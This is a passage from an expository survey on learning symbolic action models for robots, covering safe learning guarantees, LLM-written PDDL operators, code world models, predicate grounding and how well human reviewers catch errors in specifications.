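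| `(lamp-on)` | true | false | true | deleted |

In each use, `(holding ?x)` became true while `(on ?x ?t)` and `(hand-empty)` became false, so the learner gets the effects exactly right. Four of the six remaining preconditions are real. `(not (holding ?x))` is redundant, since a robot with an empty gripper isn't holding anything. `(clean ?x)` is wrong, and the learner keeps it until a trace shows the robot picking up something dirty.

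The learned preconditions may include unnecessary conditions, but they never omit a real one. A real precondition holds before every successful use, so step 2 never deletes it. The learner can miss effects, but only where the omission is harmless. Suppose the robot also has a `wash` operator, and all the recorded dishes were already clean when the robot washed them. `clean` never becomes true in the recordings, so the learner leaves it out of the effects of `wash`. But the learner also keeps `(clean ?x)` as a precondition, so the operator applies only to dishes that are already clean, and "no change" is the right prediction for those.

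Stern and Juba call an action model safe if every action it allows in a state is actually possible there and has the outcome the model predicts. They prove that their learner always produces a safe model, and Juba and colleagues prove the same for operators with parameters. Any plan that a planner finds with a safe model will work, but the planner may fail to find a plan for a solvable problem.

This kind of error is convenient for an overseer because every wrong precondition is listed in the model and can only block plans. The overseer can check whether the action needs each condition. But if someone rightly deletes `(clean ?x)` from the preconditions of `wash` without adding it as an effect, the model will predict that a dirty plate stays dirty after washing. The safety proof covers the preconditions and effects together, so it no longer applies once someone edits either list.

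### What the guarantee assumes

Juba and colleagues assume that the learner observes every state completely, that actions are deterministic, and that preconditions and effects are plain lists of facts, without clauses such as "if the sponge is dirty". The basic version also needs each parameter to stand for a different object. They consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. The vocabulary must also be able to express everything that matters. If the gripper needs power and no predicate represents power, a plan can fail even if the learner makes no mistakes.

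The traces must also be accurate. If a camera once reports a glass on an empty plate and the robot then picks up the plate, the learner permanently deletes the precondition `(clear ?x)`. The same happens if the robot lifts a plate with a glass on it and the lift is logged as a success because the plate ended up in the gripper. One bad record is enough to produce the missing precondition that the method is supposed to rule out. Juba and colleagues believe they could handle random sensor noise by weakening the guarantee so that it holds only with high probability. They think a safe model is probably impossible to learn if the environment is also partly random and the noise affects different facts at different, unknown rates.

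The number of traces affects how often the planner finds a plan, not whether its plans are safe. Stern and Juba suppose that the traces and the future problems come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model fails to solve at most a share ε of new problems if the number of traces *m* satisfies

*m* ≥ (2 ln *d*) |*A*| / ε × (|*X*| + log(2|*A*| / δ))

Here |*A*| is the number of concrete actions, |*X*| the number of variables that describe a state, and *d* the largest number of values that any variable can take. Since |*A*| grows with the number of objects, a robot in a full kitchen would need far more traces than one in a bare kitchen. For operators with parameters, the bound of Juba and colleagues does not depend on the number of objects:

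*m* ≥ (1/ε) × (2 ln 3 × *K* + ln(1/δ))

*K* is the number of ways to fill a predicate's arguments with an operator's parameters, summed over all predicate-operator pairs. In a small delivery domain with three operators, *K* is 6, so 324 traces are enough when ε and δ are both 5%.

In practice the learner needed far fewer. Juba and colleagues took twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, had a planner solve generated problems with the real model, and fed the traces to the learner one step at a time. The learner recovered the real model from a single trace in eleven domains and from two traces in the twelfth. But these domains have three to ten predicates, and probably few are as irrelevant as `lamp-on` is to picking up a plate. The experimenters also stopped once the learned model was equivalent to the real one. Someone without the real model wouldn't know when to stop,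 because they couldn't tell whether `(clean ?x)` remains because it is necessary or because nobody has tried a dirty plate.

Learning two models can expose such doubts. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes a method that computes a compact representation of all the models that fit the traces, then extracts a sound one and a complete one. The sound model yields only valid plans. The complete model may yield invalid plans, but it always has a plan if the real model has one, and failed actions can also be used to refine it. After the three uses above, `(clean ?x)` would be in the sound model but not the complete one. An overseer could treat the differences between the two models as a list of questions that the traces leave open.

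### Hidden objects, images and conditional effects

Robots usually record camera images rather than lists of facts, and their own arms block part of the view. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner called NeSyAM, trained on sequences of images, the actions between them, and a symbolic description of only the final state. NeSyAM has to learn which facts the images show and work out the operators at the same time. For each operator and predicate, it classifies the predicate as a precondition that stays true, an added effect, a precondition that the action deletes, or not involved.

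The six domains, which include block stacking and the sliding-tile puzzle, had 191 such pairs, and the predicate mattered to the action in 90 of them. With a full view, NeSyAM got all 90 right. When the experimenters masked random parts of the images, it still got 88 right, while ROSAME-I, an earlier method, fell from 87 to 61. But on the other 101 pairs, where the right answer was "not involved", NeSyAM got only about 28 right with a full view, compared with about 96 for ROSAME-I. A person reading NeSyAM's operators would find about four spurious entries for every five correct ones.

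Kikaj and colleagues trace the spurious entries to the same ambiguity that keeps `(clean ?x)` in `pick-up`. If a fact was true before and after every successful use of an action, the traces don't show whether the action requires it. ROSAME-I resolves this with a preference built into its training, whereas NeSyAM relies on the traces alone. Kikaj and colleagues suggest adding a preference for labelling such facts "not involved", or collecting traces in which the irrelevant facts are sometimes false. NeSyAM has no safety guarantee, so some of its spurious entries may be effects, which make the model predict the wrong next state.

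In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) study how little information a log can contain and still be enough to learn an action model. In one example, an agent carries packages around a grid, and the log records only commands such as "right", "pick this object" and "drop", together with the agent's position and the layout of the grid. Their learner can work out the rest, including predicates it creates for where each package is and what the agent is holding. They prove under what conditions the learned model is equivalent to the hidden one. Their results cover predicates that a log systematically leaves out, but not sensor errors.

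Learning conditional effects brings a model closer to predicting side effects like the falling glass. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) uses a robot wiping a plate with a sponge as its main example. If the sponge is dirty, the plate gets dirtier, and if a soda can is standing on the plate, wiping knocks it off. An ordinary STRIPS operator can't represent this last effect because the can isn't a parameter of the wiping action.

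Their system, OHCAM, keeps several hypotheses about when each effect occurs. It scores a hypothesis with

*L* = |*C*| log α + (wrong predictions) log ε

where |*C*| is the number of conditions in the hypothesis, and α and ε lie between 0 and 1. Every additional condition and every wrong prediction therefore lowers the score, but a single misread image can't rule out the correct hypothesis. OHCAM considers more complicated conditions only when they could improve on the best score so far. It chooses its next actions by looking for those on whose outcomes the remaining hypotheses disagree most.

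After 100 actions of practice, OHCAM's models solved at least 96% of new problems in five of six benchmark domains and 70% in the sixth. Conditional-SAM, an extension of safe learning to conditional effects, learned from expert demonstrations and solved 98% or more in two domains, 82% and 60% in two others, and 10% or less in the last two. Jewett and colleagues explain that Conditional-SAM's strict safety threshold required more data than it had, so it learned overly restrictive conditions in the larger domains. They also tested OHCAM on a real robot arm with about 5% noise. After 250 practice actions, its model solved all fifteen test tasks, while a model without conditional effects solved 20% of the tasks in one set and 40% in the other.

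These results are good, but OHCAM lacks the two properties that make safe learning convenient for an overseer. It treats a condition as irrelevant until the data suggest otherwise, so its remaining errors are more likely to be missing conditions. The robot also learns about the soda can by knocking it over.

### Operators from text

Language models need no traces. For each action, Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the domain, a short description of the action, and a list of the predicates it had already introduced. After the last action, they repeated the process with the full list, because a predicate introduced for one action could lead GPT-4 to add a missing precondition to another. For instance, GPT-4 might not account for closed cupboards until it has dealt with the action of opening one.

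The experiments, run in May 2023, covered three domains with 41 actions in total: 22 for the household robot, 6 for a logistics domain and 13 for changing tyres. Graduate students who knew PDDL corrected the results. Each correction counted as one error, whether it removed an irrelevant precondition, added a missing one, replaced a wrong predicate or supplied a missing parameter. GPT-4 made 59 errors, of which three were syntactic and 56 factual. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350, and some of its models were too garbled for an exact count.

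The corrected models contained 433 parameters and literals (facts or negated facts in preconditions and effects), or about seven for every correction. The household domain needed 53 of the corrections, about one for every five parameters and literals, while the other two domains together needed only six, or one for every 27. Those two are standard competition domains whose PDDL files have been on the internet for decades. The count also includes harmless redundancies. For example, GPT-4 sometimes required an object to be `pickupable` when the operator already required the robot to be holding it, which makes the operator longer without changing any plan.

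The errors were easy to repair once they had been found. GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors in response to 59 messages in plain English. Of the three additional messages, one repeated a correction and two dealt with errors that GPT-4 had introduced while fixing others. A planner using the corrected models solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the logistics tasks, and failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. GPT-4 planning by itself solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the logistics tasks. But the messages came from experts who had already located each error, so the number of messages is weak evidence of how hard the errors were to find.

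Three domains are a small sample. *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 103. The team started with 1,801 PDDL files, removed duplicates and low-quality files, and had annotators write a description for each of the 103 domains. Each description lists the predicates and explains each action's general purpose, but deliberately leaves out the preconditions and effects. To test how much a language model might have memorized, the team had GPT-4 continue each file from its first 20 tokens. The overlap with the real files averaged 0.04, compared with 0.47 for the domains in earlier work, including that of Guan and colleagues.

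Hu and colleagues tested 16 language models. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but even its F1 scores were below 60% on both preconditions and effects before any error correction. With feedback from a syntax checker, the share of GPT-4o-mini's world models that a standard parser accepted rose from 48.5% to 72.3% after three attempts. Hu and colleagues also checked the errors by hand and found that most were missing essential preconditions or effects. Such omissions are the opposite of what safe learning produces, and they are worse for a reader.

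The scores date from early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since. The scores also overstate the errors somewhat, because a model can lose points for differing from the reference even where the description leaves the choice open. For example, if a description does not say whether a robot must be standing next to a table to pick something up, a model that omits the condition may be sensible.

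Newer systems try to work without experts and reference models. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the predicates and operators from concise descriptions. A syntax checker and a second language model then check each operator, and several planners try to solve a sample problem with the resulting model. If all the planners fail, language-model agents debate the likely cause and revise the model. Liu and colleagues report that their system solves a substantially larger share of problems than earlier methods on ten competition domains.

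The process stops as soon as one planner finds any plan for the sample problem. Finding a plan shows that the model isn't too strict to allow one, but it doesn't show that the plan would work. If the task were to move the plate from under the glass, the `pick-up` operator without `(clear ?x)` would pass immediately with its three-step plan. A missing precondition makes a plan easier to find, so this test is least likely to catch the errors that Hu and colleagues found to be most common.

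### World models in code

The highest accuracy figures come from games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's written rules and five recorded playthroughs, and had it write a Python simulator. The simulator has to compute the next state, the legal moves, what each player can see, the rewards, and whether the game is over.

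Every recorded step then becomes a set of automatic tests, which check whether the program predicts the recorded next state, allows the recorded legal moves, assigns the right reward, and runs without crashing. If a test fails, Gemini gets the error message and tries to repair the program. The system keeps several versions and usually picks one that passes many tests or has had few repairs to repair next. It stops when a version passes every test, or after 500 calls to Gemini. To find out whether the final program generalizes, Lehrach and colleagues measured its transition accuracy on 10,000 steps from 100 other games.

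| Game | Hidden information | Accuracy on held-out steps | Average calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | no | 100% | 2 |
| Connect four | no | 100% | 2 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | no | 100% | 2.4 |
| Generalized chess (new) | no | 100% | 5.2 |
| Backgammon | no | 99.9% | 16.8 |
| Quadranto (new) | yes | 100% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | yes | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | yes | 98.3% | 23 |
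| Hand of war (new) | yes | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | yes | 74.6% | 500 |

Lehrach and colleagues invented the four games marked as new, so Gemini could not have memorized code for them. Gin rummy was the exception in accuracy, at 79% in the paper's text and 75% in its table of results. They attribute the lower accuracy to the game's scoring, which takes several dependent steps that are hard to reconstruct from a few games.

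Gemini had the complete rules, while the language models in Hu and colleagues' benchmark had to guess the preconditions, so comparing their results doesn't show that Python is easier to get right than PDDL. Gemini also had a list of the legal moves at every step, so a program that allowed an illegal move would fail a test. A household robot's log, by contrast, contains what the robot did, and perhaps a few failures, but not everything it could or could not have done at each moment.

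In every game except gin rummy, the final programs passed all the tests from the five recorded matches, but in four of those nine games they still made mistakes on held-out steps. The players in the recorded matches moved at random, while some of the held-out matches were played by a strong search program, which may reach situations that random players seldom do.

The gap was larger when the recordings did not reveal the hidden cards. The tests could then check only whether the program and a function that guesses the hidden events together reproduced what a player had seen. In the bargaining game, this function passed all its training tests but only 67% of the held-out ones.

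### Why the measures disagree

These studies measure accuracy in three ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. F1 compares the lines of a model with those of a reference model. Transition accuracy compares predictions with outcomes, and planning success counts the tasks an agent completes.

This example compares three imperfect versions of `pick-up` with the original, which has four preconditions. The lax one lacks `(clear ?x)`. The wordy one adds two preconditions, `(not (holding ?x))` and `(pickupable ?x)`, that make no difference in a kitchen where every item is pickupable. The strict one adds `(clean ?x)`. The test for each version is 100 attempts to pick something up: 75 involve a clean item with nothing on it, 20 a dirty item with nothing on it, and 5 a clean plate with a glass on it. The planner then has two tasks, moving the plate from under the glass and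 moving a dirty plate.

| Version | Precondition F1 | Transition accuracy | Plate under a glass | Dirty plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.86 | 95% | glass falls | works |
| Wordy | 0.80 | 100% | works | works |
| Strict | 0.89 | 80% | works | no plan |

The wordy version works perfectly in use but has the lowest F1 score. The strict version has the highest F1 score and the lowest transition accuracy, but it never causes an accident. The lax version ranks second on both measures and is the only one that breaks anything.

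Each measure has a weakness. F1 gives every line the same weight and penalizes harmless redundancy. Transition accuracy depends on which situations are tested. If all 100 attempts involved clean items with nothing on them, all three versions would score 100%. Juba and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model with correct effects and no preconditions. It is consistent with every possible trace of successful actions, but it also permits every mistake. Planning success also depends on which tasks are chosen, and it doesn't show which line is wrong.

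Lehrach and colleagues' results for Hand of war, a card game, also show that a more accurate simulator does not always lead to better play. One version of their agent used a simulator with 98.1% transition accuracy and lost more games than it won against an opponent that moved at random. Another version used a simulator with 97.8% transition accuracy and won about 60% of its games against the same opponent. The two versions differ in how they guess the hidden cards, which transition accuracy does not measure.

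An overseer who hears that a model is 95% accurate should therefore ask which situations the test covered, and whether the errors in the remaining 5% block plans or cause damage. Even a perfect F1 score shows only that the symbols match. Guan and colleagues assume that the robot always reads the facts correctly from its surroundings.

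## Whether predicates mean what their names say

A planner only checks whether symbols match, so renaming the predicates consistently leaves its plans unchanged. Here is `pick-up` with every name replaced:

```
(:action a1
  :parameters   (?x - item ?t - table)
  :precondition (and (p1 ?t) (p2 ?x ?t) (p3 ?x) (p4))
  :effect       (and (p5 ?x) (not (p2 ?x ?t)) (not (p4))))
```

If we make the same replacements in the other operators, the initial state and the goal, the planner still finds the five-step plan. If we then delete `(p3 ?x)`, it finds the three-step plan that breaks the glass. A reader might have noticed that `clear` was missing, but has little chance of noticing that `p3` is.

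When Xi, Gould and Thiébaux score a learned model in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026), they treat action names as pure symbols, so swapping the names of two actions with the same kinds of parameters gives an equally valid version of the model. They try every such swap and count errors under the best one.

Bad names can also make a correct model look wrong. Suppose somebody swaps `clear` and `clean` throughout the specification and in the program that turns camera images into facts. The robot behaves exactly as before, but a reader will see that `pick-up` requires a clean item and doesn't require a clear one, and will report two errors that don't exist. If somebody swaps the names only in the specification, the reader sees the same text, but both errors are real.

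The robot's behavior depends on which operators mention a predicate and on the predicate's grounding, which is what makes the robot record the predicate as true. The reader usually sees only the operators and the predicate's name, and has to infer the grounding from the name.

### McDermott's warning

Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) warned about "wishful mnemonics", names that programmers give to parts of a program without evidence that the parts do what the names mean. Readers then mistake the programmer's hope for a description of what the program does. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives the examples UNDERSTAND and GOAL. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists wishful mnemonics among the three mistakes by AI researchers on which McDermott's paper focuses.

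A predicate's name in an action model is somewhat more reliable than the name of a routine called UNDERSTAND, because the operators constrain what the predicate can mean. Lifting the glass off the plate makes the plate `clear`, and putting the glass back makes it not `clear`, as the word implies. But other conditions can fit the same pattern. Suppose a network learned `clear` from images in which only mugs and bowls stood on plates. It might have learned to check whether the camera can see the plate's upper surface. This condition changes at the right moments for every mug and bowl, so the operators look correct and pass their tests. But the camera can see through a glass, so the network would label a plate `clear` even with a glass on it.

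One published example is in *From Reals to Logic and Back*, by Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava. Their program learns from unannotated recordings of robot movements. It looks for relative positions of two objects that successful movements often pass through, and creates a relation for each region of such positions. One relation is true whenever the gripper is in a certain region around a can. Shah and colleagues describe this relation as equivalent to `Holding`, and the action of moving into the region as `Pickup`. But the relation is true even if the gripper is in that region and still open. It works well enough for planning, because the robot in the recordings had little reason to put its gripper there except to pick up the can. However, a reader who takes the name `Holding` literally will expect the can to move with the gripper whenever the relation is true.

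### Names that people supply

People can choose the predicates and leave only the operators and the grounding to a learner, as in ROSAME-I, the system Kikaj and colleagues used for comparison. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces*, Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2024) give ROSAME-I the names of the predicates and actions, the kinds of objects each applies to, and traces of images and actions. One network estimates from each image how likely each fact is to be true. Another part of the system estimates the preconditions and effects of each action, and training pushes the two to agree about what each action changed.

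People label the facts in the final state of every trace, because agreement alone would not attach the names to the right conditions. Training carries this information back to the earlier images. In the version without recorded actions, Xi and colleagues label the initial state too. They warn that the networks can otherwise settle on states, actions and operators that fit each other but don't describe what happened. To counter this, a separate optimization program periodically computes a logically consistent account of a few traces, and the networks train on its corrections.

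A model's operators can be correct even when its grounding is not. In one domain of the 2024 experiments, a robot carried balls between two rooms. ROSAME-I's operators had no errors, but its network read only 90.5% of the facts correctly from the images. A state in this domain has 28 possible facts, so the network got between two and three wrong per state on average. An overseer who compared the operators with the reference model would not have found these errors.

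*ViPlan* shows that wrong facts can make plans fail. People wrote its predicates and operators, and a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) supplies the facts by answering yes-no questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The planner solved 46% of the block-stacking tasks on average, but only 5% of the household tasks. The researchers had checked that a planner with the true facts from the simulator could solve every household task, so the operators did not cause the failures. Even the strongest models they tested were below 90% accuracy on the predicates `nextto`, `open` and `reachable`.

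An episode can require up to 120 of these answers, and one wrong answer can ruin it. If errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy would get all 120 right only 30% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would do so 89% of the time. As a safeguard, the system checks the expected effects after every action and reads the whole state again if something doesn't match. But the same vision-language model does the checking, so it can repeat its mistake.

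### Predicates without names

Latplan, developed by Masataro Asai and colleagues, needs no vocabulary from people. It learns from pairs of unlabelled images, taken before and after an action:

1. One network, the encoder, turns each image into a row of bits. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from the bits alone. Training continues until the rebuilt images resemble the originals, so the bits have to preserve whatever differs from image to image.
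2. The system learns actions from how the bits change. Each action requires some bits to have certain values and switches some on or off.
3. To set a new task, a person supplies one image of the initial state and one of the goal, and the encoder turns both into bits.
4. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the first row of bits to the second.

An operator for lifting the plate might look like this:

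```
(:action a41
  :precondition (and (z3) (z17) (not (z22)))
  :effect       (and (z9) (z22) (not (z3))))
```

This model is formally explicit, since a planner can run it, a person can delete a line, and a program can prove which states are reachable. But training only requires that the bits together be enough to reconstruct the image, so no single bit has to correspond to anything people have a word for. For example, `z17` might be on either when the plate is on the table and the lamp is lit, or when the glass is on the left. To work out what it means, a person could collect images in which it is on and look for what they have in common, which is much like interpreting a unit in a neural network.

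Xi and colleagues say Latplan's models are uninterpretable and therefore hard to verify and evaluate. Its operators also have no parameters and are tied to a fixed set of objects, so restoring a missing precondition for the plate doesn't restore it for the mug. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) also learns yes-no predicates without names. It trains a classifier to read them from images and uses them to search for plans. The classifier gives a probability for each predicate, but the program rounds it to yes or no before planning, so the planner treats a near tie like a certainty.

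The lack of a meaningful name matters less if a predicate has a readable definition. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns to cross a grid with lava in a computer game. Its finished model has 43 rules, 28 of which define predicates that the agent invented and gave names like `p2` and `p5`. The researchers worked out afterward that `p2` means moving and `p5` means moving into lava. Anyone can check this by tracing the rules back to the basic predicates, which people supplied. The agent receives the state of the game as facts, so it doesn't need a classifier to determine which basic predicates are true, as a robot with a camera would.

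### Predicates that a language model invents and names

Recent systems have a language model invent and name predicates. In *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), a robot starts with a few skills, such as picking and stacking, and no predicates. It tries the skills in various situations. When the current model predicts that two attempts at the same skill will succeed but one fails, the system shows both cases to GPT-5 and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. It keeps the predicate if operators that use it explain enough of the recorded attempts.

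In a simulated kitchen, the system invented the predicate that protects the glass. GPT-5 named it `top_surface_clear` and defined it as true when no pickupable object rests on the item, and the learner made it a precondition for picking things up. The simulator's vocabulary had no equivalent, and a planner limited to that vocabulary kept trying to pull items from the bottom of a stack.

To find out whether such a predicate holds, the system shows GPT-5 an image and asks. *TANDEM* (2026) takes the same approach. Its example is the predicate `IsOpen(x)`, with the definition "x is open". For each predicate there is a classifier

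*g*(*o*, *b*) ∈ {0, 1}

where *o* is an image and *b* says which objects to check. For a box, a vision-language model judges whether the box in the image is open.

As with the yes-no questions in *ViPlan*, the words here affect the robot. If we replaced the name and definition with `p17`, the planner would work as before, but the classifier would have nothing to check. This partly answers McDermott, because the words that the overseer reads are also the instructions for the test. But the vision-language model may apply them differently from the overseer, or fail to see what is in the picture. For example, "open" leaves it unclear whether a box with its lid ajar counts. The selection step doesn't settle what a predicate means either, because it only checks that the classifier's answers help explain which attempts succeeded. In the kitchen, a test for whether the camera can see the plate's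 surface would pass until someone used a glass.

### What classifier errors do to plans

Yang and colleagues measured these errors on two real robots. One, a single arm at a table, had six learned predicates. The percentages below are the share of images in which GPT-5 judged a predicate correctly for every relevant object. The two predicates not shown, both about plates, scored 100% in all four rows.

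| Test images | `gripper_empty` | `holding` | `mug_full` | `stacked_on` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Closer camera | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| More distant camera | 80% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 90% | 90% | 100% | 73% |

Average accuracy over predicates is a poor guide to how often plans will fail. In the main experiment, accuracy averaged 86.7% over all six predicates, but `gripper_empty` and `holding` caused every planning failure. Yang and colleagues traced the mistakes to a sponge, which probably caused them because its colour was too close to the background. On the second robot, which had two arms, accuracy averaged 98.5%. Most of its planning failures came from `coated`, which records whether there is peanut butter on the knife and which GPT-5 judged correctly 88% of the time.

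If the robot in our kitchen is holding a sponge but its symbolic state wrongly includes `(hand-empty)`, that state can satisfy the preconditions of `pick-up` for the plate, and the planner sends a full gripper to grasp it. The first section described the same accident, caused by an operator that lacked the effect `(not (hand-empty))`. This time the operator is complete, so rereading it won't reveal the error.

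Checking the predicates against each other might not help either. `gripper_empty` and `holding` failed at almost the same time, so they were consistent with each other but wrong. Yang and colleagues also prove that their learned models approach the correct one as the robot collects more data, but the proof assumes that GPT-5 judges the predicates correctly.

Surprisingly, operators written by a human expert, which did best in simulation, did worse than the learned ones on the single-arm robot. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may judge predicates more reliably when it wrote the definitions itself. The experiment had only fifteen problems, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, an overseer who rewrites a definition to make it clearer to people could make the robot less accurate.

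One response is to plan with the classifier's uncertainty instead of discarding it. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) combines vision-language models with planning over several possible states. The most cautious version, conformant planning, accepts only plans that reach the goal from every state that might be the real one. If it is uncertain whether the gripper is empty, the plan has to work in both cases. This doesn't help when the classifier gives a wrong answer about the sponge with high confidence.

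### Testing one predicate at a time

Defenders of explicit models can reply that grounding can at least be tested one predicate at a time. A person can look at a picture and decide whether `holding` is true of it. The sponge example supports this reply. By testing individual predicates, Yang and colleagues traced a set of failed plans to two predicates, then to one object, and suggested a likely cause, though they did so after the plans had failed.

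Such a test needs correct answers to compare with. Nobody has these for a newly invented predicate, so Yang and colleagues had to check the images by hand. The predicate's definition must also be precise enough for two people to agree on the answer. The work grows quickly with the number of objects, because each predicate applies to many combinations of them. Yang and colleagues had only eleven facts to check per image for their single-arm robot, but in a kitchen with twenty items, `stacked` alone covers 380 ordered pairs.

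The images have to include the cases in which a mistake would be dangerous. For `clear`, these are images of plates with something on them, and ordinary recordings may contain few. To be 95% confident that the classifier wrongly calls such plates clear less than 1% of the time, the overseer needs about 300 independent images of them, all classified correctly, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With only five images, all classified correctly, the error rate could be as high as 45% at the same confidence level. Yang and colleagues arranged the objects in five ways for each camera position and lighting condition. Five arrangements were enough to show that accuracy varies with the conditions, but far too few to certify any of the predicates that scored 100%.

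A second classifier can reduce the number of images an overseer has to label. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, on a small set of images. Qwen3-VL was right about `gripper_empty` every time, compared with 60% of the time for GPT-5, but it made mistakes about whether a plate was dirty, while GPT-5 made none. An overseer could label only the images on which two such models disagree, but might miss the mistakes they share.

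Good results also don't always carry over to new conditions. In the table, `holding` fell from 100% to 80% when the camera moved farther away, and `stacked_on` fell to 73% with new objects, partly because a small plate can look like a saucer. The overseer would have to repeat the tests whenever the camera, lighting, dishes or vision-language model changed.

Even a flawless classifier only applies a predicate as defined, and the definition may not match the name. GPT-5's definition of `top_surface_clear` covers only pickupable objects, so a plate full of soup counts as clear. Labeling the plate clear would be correct under that definition, and a plan to lift it would be valid, because `pick-up` doesn't require the robot to keep the plate level. An overseer who reads only the name would probably assume that the predicate accounts for the soup.

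## Whether people find errors by reading a model

Even if the predicates mean what their names suggest and the robot reads every fact correctly, an overseer looking at the damaged `pick-up` operator still has to notice that `(clear ?x)` is missing. Reading a model can involve several tasks, some harder than others. Predicting what the agent will do only requires following the rules as written. Judging whether everything the rules permit is acceptable requires thinking about many possible plans. Noticing a missing rule requires comparing the text with what one knows about kitchens. People might be good at predicting and bad at the other two, so an experiment on one task is uncertain evidence about the others.

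### Planted errors in PDDL files

The most direct test is to plant errors in an action model and count how many of them people find. Strobel and Kirsch (2020), in *MyPDDL*, did this to evaluate an editor that colours PDDL code. Eight people who had never used PDDL watched a half-hour tutorial. They then had six minutes per file to find 17 errors in each of two 54-line PDDL files, one about deliveries and one about making coffee. For one file, the editor coloured the correct code and left mistakes white.

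On average, people found 7.6 of the 17 errors (45%) without the colours and 10.3 (61%) with them. Two people found all 17 with the colours, and nobody did without them.

Recall of 45% after half an hour of training and six minutes of reading isn't bad, but most of the errors were typos. The coffee file has `:preconditions` where PDDL requires `:precondition`, a variable called `?fu` that should be `?f`, and a type called `cjp` that is presumably meant to be a cup. A parser can find mistakes like these without human help, and Guan and colleagues' system already leaves them to a syntax checker.

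As printed, the coffee file also contains an error that a parser would accept. The operator for gripping an item adds the fact that the robot has the item but doesn't delete the fact that the item is on the furniture. A second robot could therefore grip the same cup from the same table. Strobel and Kirsch report only totals, so readers can't tell whether any participant noticed this error. They also don't report how many correct lines people flagged as errors, so the precision is unknown.

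In Guan and colleagues' study, the experts who corrected GPT-4's operators did look for factual errors. But the study used their corrections as the standard for what counted as an error, so the share of errors they found is also unknown. Evidence on how well people catch errors of meaning has to come from experiments with other kinds of specification.

### Judging everything a specification permits

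Siu and colleagues gave 62 participants maps of a capture-the-flag game. Each map came with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited where the blue team's robots could be and when. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red robots, which never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases. They earned 67 cents for every correct answer, and the best performer earned another $25.

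Participants judged whether each specification was valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses. They were right 45% of the time on average. Choosing at random would give the right answer a third of the time, and always answering "valid" would give it about half the time, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were usually wrong when a specification allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and it fits their suspicion that readers stop at the first winning plan. This bias is worse for an overseer than the opposite one, because an overseer needs to catch the specifications that allow a loss.

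A made-up example illustrates how little approval from such a reader is worth. Suppose one operator in five is faulty, and a reader approves 80% of the correct operators and 60% of the faulty ones. After the reader approves an operator, the chance that it is faulty is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16

down from 0.20. Objections from the same reader are more informative, since they raise the chance to 0.33, but two out of three would still concern a correct operator. Asking a second reader helps only to the extent that the two overlook different things.

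Siu and colleagues showed people specifications as raw logical formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Afterward, people tended to prefer the English version. Users of systems that translate PDDL into English may therefore find the translation pleasant to read and still miss the errors in it.

Self-rated familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). The thirteen participants who said they were familiar with these methods had widely varying scores. They were also very confident, about equally so when right and when wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether to trust a particular approval.

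Older experiments had similar results. Siu and colleagues summarize work by Rick Vinter, who found that computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, didn't always reason logically about its formulas and relied on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to things in the real world. In a more favourable study, students in a course on formal specification interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time and logical implications 79% of the time, but incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

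### Working through examples

The participants may have done badly because they read passively. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had people construct examples before answering. The task was again to decide whether a specification guaranteed a win, which now required a single blue robot to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50%.

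One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw paths for the robot, submitting three that met the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that met it and lost to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, software rejected paths that broke the specification. The results below leave out eight people who had evidently given up and four who thought aloud.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
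|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, with little or no benefit. People's confidence again did not predict whether they were correct.

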